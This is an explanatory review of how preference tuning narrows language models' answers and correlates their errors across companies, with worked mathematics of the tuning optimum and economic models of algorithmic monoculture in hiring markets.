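# Preference-tuned language models as a source of correlated errors and uniform advice

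## Background: preference tuning, shared models and correlated errors

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, which are trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of that training rewards answers that people, or other models used in their place, prefer. This makes the models far more useful, but it may also make their answers less varied and lead models from competing companies toward the same answers. Someone who asks three chatbots for advice could then get the same opinion, including the same mistake, from all three.

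The possibility matters because so many people now use chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, about half said they use chatbots, and about a quarter said they use them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Among employed adults, 38% use them for tasks at work. Use is also concentrated on a few products. In the same survey, 44% of adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, while about one in ten or fewer use Claude or Grok.

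### From base model to assistant

Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, five more questions or an argument from an internet forum, because all of these follow questions in its training text. Everything developers do to the model after this initial training is called post-training.

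Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference tuning comes next. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which yields a preference pair of one preferred and one rejected answer. Developers can use these pairs in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher. A KL penalty usually limits how far the model's distribution of answers moves from its starting point, and the balance between score and penalty affects how much the answers narrow. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, making each preferred answer more probable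 relative to the rejected one.

Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test. This round doesn't use raters' preferences, but the model still learns to concentrate on whatever earns the reward.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the whole post-training sequence for Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The version that reasons step by step first learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers, all from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, and finally on about 105,000 prompts with checkable rewards. Another version trained on sample answers from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

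Olmo 3 therefore learned partly by copying models from other organizations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how developers also use language models as raters, letting a model decide which of two answers is better and feeding the decision back into training. One company's model could plausibly acquire another's habits through shared teachers and raters. How much these contribute in practice is harder to determine, because competing models also learn from much the same public text before post-training.

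### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate four claims. The first is narrowing, the claim that a single model gives a smaller range of answers after post-training than before. The second is convergence, the claim that models from different companies narrow toward the same answers. The third is uptake, the claim that people and institutions adopt what the models suggest. The fourth is harm, the claim that someone is worse off as a result.

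Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a news article from the University of Southern California, covers all four in a few paragraphs. It starts with chatbots "standardizing how people speak, write and think" and ends up at a threat to humanity's collective wisdom. The article reports on an opinion paper published in March 2026. The researchers who wrote the paper point to studies of several separate steps: the low variety of model output, users whose opinions moved toward those of a biased model, and groups that had fewer and less creative ideas when they used a model. They also say that cognitive diversity is shrinking worldwide, but the article gives no measurement of this.

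A researcher can test for narrowing by giving a model the same prompt many times, before and after post-training, and comparing the spread of answers. This test doesn't show whether different models have converged. If one company's assistant always recommended a detective novel and another's always recommended a biography, each would have narrowed, but a reader who consulted both would still have a choice. Some evidence suggests that recent models may follow this pattern. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared model releases from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Repeated answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 that did.

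Even if models' answers converged completely, that would not show that people follow them. Users phrase their questions differently, add their own circumstances, edit what they receive and sometimes ignore it. The Pew figures measure how many people are exposed to chatbots, not how many follow the advice. Showing harm would also require evidence on outcomes, such as who gets a job, how well a forecast performs or what readers can find to read. There may be no harm if everybody adopts the same correct answer.

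Models could share mistakes because they share preference tuning, because they share pretraining text, or because some questions mislead almost anyone. Hossain and colleagues ran a small test of the first explanation. They took three open models that served as judges of other models' answers, trained them further by reinforcement learning, and found that the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Light training of three small models cannot settle what happens in a commercial laboratory, but the result is a reason not to attribute every shared mistake to preference tuning.

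### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose ten employers each use a screener that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If the screeners err independently, the probability that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same screener, an extreme case of algorithmic monoculture, that probability rises to 20%. Each employer's own error rate is 20% in both situations, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference.

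Real screeners fall somewhere between independent and identical. To say where, researchers score each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and compute the correlation r between the scores of two deciders. Independent deciders have an r of 0 and identical ones an r of 1. From r follows an effective number of advisers. If the scores of n advisers each have variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. Correlation raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because every pair of advisers now contributes a shared part that averaging cannot remove. The same variance would result from a smaller number of independent advisers, namely

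n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten advisers with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Even with r = 0.1, ten advisers are equivalent to only about 5.3. As n grows, the equivalent number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, so a panel with r = 0.5 is never equivalent to more than two independent advisers, however large it is.

Current models' errors are substantially correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would coincide on fewer than one item in a thousand. A majority vote of the nine scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The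 scoring method weakens the result somewhat, because "correct" here means the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. Many of them disagreed, so some of the models' errors are minority readings that a good number of people share. Human annotators' judgments on such items are also correlated, and Kohli puts their effective number of independent votes at 5.8.

Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the formula, the three together are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

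Hossain and colleagues warn against reading that figure as a forecast of how well a panel will do. Independence helps only if the additional advisers are accurate enough. A majority vote of the same three models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, while a mixed panel of eleven judges, which included weaker open models, was right on 91.5% despite having an effective number of 3.8.

The correlation r also does not determine the chance that everyone fails at once. For example, the ten screeners from earlier, with an error rate of 20% and r = 0.5, might all copy one shared judgment for a random half of the applicants and decide independently for the other half. They would then jointly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If instead qualified applicants vary gradually in how hard they are to judge, and the screeners are otherwise independent, the joint rejection rate is about 3.4%. This assumes that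 difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for such a spread. Both rates are far higher than the one in ten million for fully independent screeners, but they differ by a factor of three despite having the same error rate and correlation.

### Errors, open questions and consistency

Researchers measure shared errors separately from overall agreement because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average,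 compared with the one-third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

Whether 60% is too much depends on the null model, which specifies how much agreement to expect from independent deciders. Assuming that they pick at random gives a low estimate, because a well-made multiple-choice question contains a wrong option that tempts both people and machines. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that a finding of excess agreement depends on the null model and on which models and questions a researcher includes.

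Models can make the same error only on questions that have a right answer, and many questions people ask chatbots have none. If every model suggests the same Mother's Day present, none of them has made an error, but people may get less varied advice. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) distinguishes agreement on labelled multiple-choice questions, which shows whether models make the same mistakes, from agreement on tasks without a correct answer, which shows whether they favor the same things. High agreement on one kind of task is weak evidence about agreement on the other.

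A range of mixed cases lies between the two. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort them into eight types of task in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so responses should not vary. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, so a model that gives the same correct answer every time is uniform without being wrong. A mathematics problem should lead to the same result each time, though the method may vary. At the far end are creative writing and advice, where users can reasonably want different plots or points of view.

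Some of the narrowing is the loss of bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct outputs. On a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, and the rest came from losing wrong programs. On a test of following detailed instructions, 83% remained.

Consistency can also be good when a question has no single right answer. *NoveltyBench* (2025), which introduces a test of variety in model output, gives the example of a user who asks which car to buy, where the same reply each time may be desirable. The case for consistency is stronger in official decisions. A benefits office should treat two applicants with the same record alike, and a model that gave them different decisions on different runs would be unfit for the job. This is a reason for each office to apply one rule, but not for every office to apply the same one, because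 an applicant whom a shared rule misjudges could not find an office that judges differently.

It is difficult to tell legitimate agreement from shared error. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms each ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, an outcome Kim and colleagues call systemic exclusion. With random rankings, the share would be about 0.3%. But random rankings involve no judgment, and some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor match for the job by any sensible standard. The gap between 0.3% and 20% therefore includes both the models' shared errors and their shared correct assessments.

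### Embedding similarity

Open questions have no errors to count, so researchers measure how similar the answers are, usually with embedding similarity. A program called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with related meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average score over all pairs in a collection measures how homogeneous the collection is. The method takes little compute, handles millions of documents, and can match paraphrases that share almost no words.

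The main weakness of embedding similarity is that texts on the same topic score as similar even when they differ in other ways. Qiu and colleagues give the example of two answers with a similarity of 0.852 that differed in definition, length and layout. Human annotators rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5. Across 90 pairs, the embedding score correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, but its correlation with their ratings of similarity in form was not distinguishable from zero. A method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61 for meaning. Jain and colleagues report a higher correlation of about 0.8 between embeddings and human judgments, but their 22 annotators had the easier task of saying whether two answers were meaningfully different.

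A raw score therefore means little without a comparison. The most informative comparison is between the models' answers and different people's answers to the same prompt, because both sets then share the topic to the same degree.

The choice of encoder and the length of the texts also affect measured similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92 under one encoder and 0.11 under another. They then compared the first 10 words of 20,000 long comments with one another, and did the same with the first 150 words. Under the encoder with the high baseline, average similarity rose from 0.904 for the short versions to 0.968 for the long ones, although the writers and topics were the same. That rise is eight times as large as an effect Liu reported in an earlier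 study, in which conservative users' comments appeared to grow more alike after ChatGPT's release while liberal users' comments changed far less. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically detectable.

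## Theory: why training on preferences narrows a model's answers

Similarity scores can show that a model's answers have narrowed, but they don't reveal the cause. The narrowing comes partly from the usual objective in preference tuning. The known mathematical optimum of that objective typically gives the most popular answer a far larger share of the model's output than the share of raters who prefer it.

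### The KL-penalized objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let P₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before preference tuning, and P(y) the probability afterwards. Let R(y) be the reward, meaning the score that the reward model assigns to y. Training searches for the P that maximizes

(average of R(y)) − β × KL(P‖P₀),

where the average is over answers drawn from the tuned model. The term KL(P‖P₀), called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P(y)/P₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero if the tuned model answers exactly as before, and it grows as the model shifts toward answers that used to be rare. The positive number β (beta), which the developer chooses, sets the price of that shift. The best solution is

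P\*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β × KL(P‖P\*). The first term does not depend on P. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when P equals P\*. Direct preference optimization has the same optimum.

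The exponential makes the optimum narrow. Dividing the formula for a higher-reward answer by the formula for a lower-reward one cancels Z, so the ratio of their probabilities is the starting ratio multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). If the reward gap is 0.1, that multiplier is 2.7 when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a β of 0.001 as common, and at that setting the multiplier exceeds 10^43. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so these numbers also depend on the scale of the rewards.

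### Majority amplification

To turn raters' choices into rewards, the standard reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the log odds of a rater preferring A to B equal R(A) − R(B). If a share s of raters prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap is therefore log(s/(1 − s)). Putting this gap into the ratio of probabilities gives

P\*(A)/P\*(B) = P₀(A)/P₀(B) × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and β is 0.1. Tuning raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 to the power 1/β, and 1.5^10 is about 58, so the tuned model answers A about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same result in a slightly different form, in which each answer's tuned probability is proportional to its starting probability times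 its share of raters raised to the power 1/β. In this example, that gives odds of 0.6^10 to 0.4^10, again about 58 to 1. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100.

The table shows how often the tuned model gives the majority's answer, starting from indifference.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
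| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues expect tuning to make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly all of the time even when raters have no strong preference, but the top row shows that this depends on β. With a 52% majority, it happens at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the less popular word still appears in almost a third of answers. If raters split exactly evenly, tuning doesn't change the starting ratio.

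With more than two answers, the relevant share is the proportion of people who like an answer best, if a single scale of rewards can describe their preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favor a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives each policy equal probability, the formula gives the minimum wage 99.996% of the tuned model's answers. A user would have to ask tens of thousands of times to get a different answer.

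Amplification is useful when raters disagree by mistake. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference pairs that Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this is probably random error. Amplification then works like a majority vote. If each rater recognizes the better answer 60% of the time, the tuned model can give it 98% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies if 60% of raters share a misconception. Companies that hired similar raters would then all train models that almost always repeat it. Preference tuning can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more correlated.

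Slocum and colleagues blame the loss of diversity on the KL penalty, which is meant to limit how far training changes the model. They argue that the penalty combines a deduction for answers that were unlikely before preference training with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. A single number, β, sets the strength of both, so a developer who lowers β to let the model learn better answers also lowers the bonus for variety. Removing the penalty would be worse, because the best solution would then put all of its probability on the highest-scoring answer. The penalty is therefore better described as protecting diversity too weakly than as causing its loss.

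### Typicality bias

Majority amplification requires raters to lean one way, and on many open questions they have no obvious reason to. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a general reason, which is that raters favor familiar text, and call this typicality bias. They connect it to psychological findings that people come to like what they encounter often and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

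To formalize the bias, they write the reward as

R(y) = U(y) + α log P₀(y),

where U(y) is the answer's real usefulness, and P₀(y), its probability under the base model, stands in for familiarity. The weight α (alpha) is positive if raters favor familiar text. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

P\*(y) proportional to P₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(U(y)/β).

The starting probability is now raised to a power above one. When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so how the probabilities change depends only on familiarity.

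Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is twice β, so the power is three. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 78%, 17% and 5%. The answer that was already most common now dominates, even though it is no better than the others.

The chance that two independent draws agree, called the collision probability, also rises. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, which is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%, before tuning and about 64% afterwards. The two draws could come from two users' conversations with one model, or from two companies' models that had the same starting model and tuning.

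*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured each answer's probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated α of 0.57 for Llama and 0.65 for GLM. In a second test, on four preference datasets, five other base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four datasets, so the pattern is not confined to human raters.

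The estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The estimate therefore has to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before it goes into the formula. With β = 0.1, a 100-token answer then gives a power of about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly would wrongly give 6.7. A power of three would require answers of about three tokens.

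Training can greatly amplify a modest bias like the one in the HelpSteer data. When one of two equally correct answers was more familiar to Llama by one standard deviation, the odds that it got the higher helpfulness score were about 1.42 to 1, or 59%. If the reward model learns this bias accurately and training reaches the optimum, then β = 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, 1.42^10, or about 33. The familiar answer would become 33 times more probable relative to the other, and it was usually the more probable one before training.

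The regression can't establish that raters reward familiarity for its own sake. One of two equally correct answers may be clearer, better organized or more complete, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect real quality. If so, the effect on variety would be much the same, but correcting the raters' "bias" would make the answers worse.

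### Narrow targets and self-reinforcing training

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, under common settings, better optimization would not cure narrowing, because the optimum itself is narrow. They identify two ways the optimum becomes narrow.

When rewards differ even slightly and β is small, the exponential concentrates the optimum on the highest-scoring answers. When rewards are equal, as in math problems where every correct solution earns 1, the reward factor cancels and the correct answers keep their starting ratio. A correct method that starts out 15 times rarer than another is still 15 times rarer at the optimum, whatever β is.

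When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which becomes more probable after training. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the common answer started with a probability of about 1.7% and had a reward of 0.75, while the rare one started at about 0.26% and had a reward of 1. The formula makes them equally probable when β is about 0.13. The common answer was more probable at β = 0.15, and the rare one at β = 0.10. Raising β is thus an imperfect remedy for narrowness, because it also favors worse answers that were common to begin with.

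They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either digit. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one of the digits, usually 1, which the starting model favored. At the optimum, equal rewards should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged, so unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, something in the training process must have added to the narrowing.

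Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a candidate. They study what happens during training when the objective is the average reward alone. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. In their idealized model, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate

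(probability of i × advantage of i) − (probability of j × advantage of j).

Two answers with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one is sampled more often during training, so it is reinforced more and becomes even more common.

Suppose the answers that start at 50% and 30% are both correct and earn 1, while the one at 20% is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, so the first gets a push of 0.10 and the second a push of 0.06. If we follow the equation forward, the two correct answers are at about 78% and 21% when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and at about 90% and 10% when it has fallen to 0.1%. The model has become more accurate but less varied, even though both correct answers earn the same reward.

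Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, even with equal rewards. Their equation supports this only if some answers receive lower rewards than others, because if all possible answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and training would change nothing. The derivation also omits the KL penalty, which pulls the ratio back toward its starting value. They later describe the penalty as opposing collapse and needing careful tuning. In a simple grid simulation, a related bonus for randomness did not prevent collapse. Two destinations had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other, and standard training ended with nearly all of its samples at the first.

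The two accounts are compatible. GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training with a KL penalty would end if it ran to completion, and Sinha and colleagues describe a pressure that acts during training. When β is small, the pull back toward the starting ratio is weak, and training may stop well before that pull has had much effect. That would explain the runs that settled on a single digit, although neither group tested this directly.

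### Nonzero probabilities as a safeguard

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to insert errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them, and they want the first to keep producing varied errors. They prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer with a positive starting probability also has a positive probability at the optimum. This follows because P\*(y) is a positive starting probability times an exponential, which is always positive, divided by a finite sum.

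The theorem is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. In the example where 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the other answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so almost no user would ever see it. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the remaining probability is below 10^−43. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty shrinks. The variety of advice depends on whether good alternatives appear often enough for people to encounter them, which a positive probability alone doesn't guarantee.

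### What the mathematics leaves open

The formulas show the direction of these pressures, but not how much they change a real model. That depends on β, the scale of the rewards, how accurately the reward model reflects raters' preferences, and how close training comes to the optimum before it stops. A developer may also add training stages or change the objective. Measuring the size of the effect requires comparing models before and after post-training.

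The theory also doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, whose target is the distribution of the sample answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove that a model's collision probability differs from that of the source it imitates by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that imitates its source closely must therefore be about as varied as the source, while one trained on too little data can be less varied or more varied than it. Imitation doesn't inherently narrow a model's answers, but a model that copies a narrow source will become narrow.

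Sharpening can also make different companies' models agree less often. Suppose one company's model gives three equally good answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another's gives them with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The two models agree in 34% of draws. If tuning cubes these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, each model gives its most likely answer even more often, and agreement falls to about 27%.

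Differences between raters have an even stronger effect. If two companies' models start out choosing A and B equally often, they agree half the time. If 60% of each company's raters prefer A, tuning with β = 0.1 raises agreement to about 97%. If 60% of one company's raters prefer A and 60% of the other's prefer B, agreement drops to about 3%.

Models therefore converge only if they have similar starting distributions, their raters have similar tastes, or both. Shared training text and shared raters make some similarity likely. The HelpSteer results are consistent with this, because base models from two developers both assigned higher probability to the answers that raters found more helpful. But two models can assign higher probability to the same answer in a given pair and still differ in which answer they are most likely to write out of all the possible ones.

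## Theory: what happens when many institutions use one algorithm

If models from different companies converge, institutions that rely on them will tend to make the same decisions about the same people. Researchers have studied the consequences mainly in hiring, and mainly in the extreme case of algorithmic monoculture, where every employer uses the same algorithm. They compare it with polyculture, where each employer uses a different one. Most of this theory doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it applies to language models to the extent that their errors coincide.

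### Better for each firm, worse for both

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but the firms see only rankings that contain random errors. Each firm can use either its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order. The first firm takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the second takes the top remaining candidate on its ranking.

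Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and worth 1 to either firm, while the other two are interchangeable and worth 0. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

If both firms use human evaluators, the first to hire gets the outstanding candidate 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm hires that candidate if its own evaluator ranked them first (60%), or second behind the person the first firm just hired (half of 20%). The chance that either firm hires the outstanding candidate is therefore 60% + 40% × 70%, or 88%. If both use the algorithm, the first firm gets the outstanding candidate 70% of the time, and the second firm does so only when the shared ranking puts that candidate second (15%), for a total of 85%.

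But neither firm has a reason to go back to its human evaluator. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over going first and second.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| a human | 44% | 40.5% |
| the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm gives each firm better odds whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up with 42.5% each, when they could have had 44%. If the algorithm's misses always split evenly between second and third place, this outcome occurs only when it ranks the outstanding candidate first between about 67% and 76% of the time. With a weaker algorithm, at least one firm would keep its human evaluator, and with a stronger one, both firms would gain.

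Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates such a trap, provided that two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either ranking must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that ranking. A firm that hires second then does better with an independent ranking than by taking the next candidate on its competitor's. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because good candidates are then more likely to remain.

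Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less probable with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The first condition fails in the Plackett–Luce model, which is also standard. There, choosing from a new independent ranking is exactly as good as taking the next candidate on the shared one, and sharing an algorithm does no harm. With 15 candidates and a type of error that is more often extreme, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which a firm does better by using its competitor's ranking than an equally accurate independent one.

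The losses in their numerical examples are small. In an example with three candidates, the firms' hires were worth about 4% less under the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. The new finding is that the loss occurs in normal operation, whereas earlier warnings about monoculture concerned a sudden change that makes every copy of an algorithm fail at once.

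Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how large the loss can get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that the firms' hires are together worth at least half of what the best possible set of ranking choices would yield, provided that no candidate has negative value and no firm could gain by changing its choice. This limit on the loss holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, and no smaller limit holds in general.

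The proof starts from the candidate each firm would hire under the best set of choices, which gives the highest total value. In the actual market, an earlier firm may already have hired that candidate. If the candidates already hired account for at least half of the highest total, the actual total is at least half as well. Otherwise, the candidates still available when their firms' turns come account for more than half. Each firm could then, on average, do at least as well as hiring its available candidate by switching to the ranking it would use under the best set of choices. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting at least half of the highest total.

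This guarantee requires, roughly, that every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. It weakens as rankings depart from this condition, and disappears if there is no restriction on how far they can depart. An algorithm that regularly ranks strong applicants with unusual careers below weaker ones violates the condition. The guarantee is therefore weakest for systematic errors, including any that preference tuning might introduce into several companies' models.

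### Many firms and many applicants

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg extend the analysis to large markets. Each applicant has a true value, and firms see that value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms make the same error about a given applicant, while under polyculture their errors are independent. Applicants differ in which firms they prefer, and there are fewer jobs than applicants.

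Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In their model, all firms then share one cutoff. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant who scores above the cutoff, applicants accept their favorite offer, and the cutoff is at the level that exactly fills the jobs. Under monoculture, applicants have one shared score and get a job if it exceeds the cutoff. Under polyculture, they have many scores and only the highest needs to exceed the cutoff, so the cutoff has to be higher.

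For example, suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half of the applicants. The cutoff is 0.5 under monoculture and about 0.96 with 25 independent firms. Peng and Garg's formulas then give these probabilities:

| Applicant's true value | Monoculture: gets a job, always at favorite firm | Polyculture: gets a job | Polyculture: gets a job at favorite firm |
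|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.99% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Polyculture sorts applicants almost perfectly here, even though each firm's judgment is poor. With 25 scores, nearly everyone gets at least one that overestimates them by almost the largest possible amount, so ranking applicants by their highest score comes close to ranking them by their true value. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the best applicants become certain to get jobs and the others certain not to. This holds even if the independent judgments are much noisier than the shared algorithm, whose mistakes stay the same no matter how many firms use it.

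The result assumes that very large errors are rare enough. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for errors that are often extreme, as Hedden and Raghavan point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). One erroneously high score is then enough to get a job, and with very many firms, every applicant has the same chance regardless of ability.

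Applicants face a trade-off. Under monoculture, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can choose among them. In the table, an applicant with a value of 0.6 has a 60% chance of a job at their favorite firm and a 40% chance of no job. Under polyculture, the same applicant almost certainly gets a job, but rarely at that firm. Peng and Garg also simulated markets in which applicants largely agree on which firms are best. Firms still hired better applicants under polyculture, and applicants who found jobs still got firms they liked more under monoculture.

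Extra applications help only under polyculture, where each one is another chance at a lucky score. Polyculture therefore favors people who can afford to apply widely. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a shared form for US college admissions, in which students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

The same number of people get jobs under both systems, because that number equals the number of jobs. Peng and Garg therefore reject the common assumption that monoculture causes more people to be rejected by every firm, though it does change which people are. They add that their results don't address biases that a shared algorithm could spread, and that monoculture might do more harm where firms want different strengths.

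### The argument from systemic rejection

Philosophers have objected to monoculture mainly because of how it affects the people who are rejected. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, start from the premise that every selection method misjudges some qualified people. A manager may interview only people who enjoy puns, and an algorithm's criteria may be just as arbitrary.

They then argue, against a common intuition, that a single arbitrary rejection usually doesn't wrong anyone. They call a criterion arbitrary if it fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims. An employer that uses such a criterion acts foolishly, but applicants have no general right to be judged by an employer that pursues its aims well.

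Their next premise is that a thousand managers have different quirks, so an applicant rejected because of one manager's quirk can apply elsewhere. If one algorithm replaces them all, or if their separate algorithms learned from the same data, the applicant may run into the same quirk everywhere. Creel made this contrast in the abstract of a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), where she described human mistakes as typically varied.

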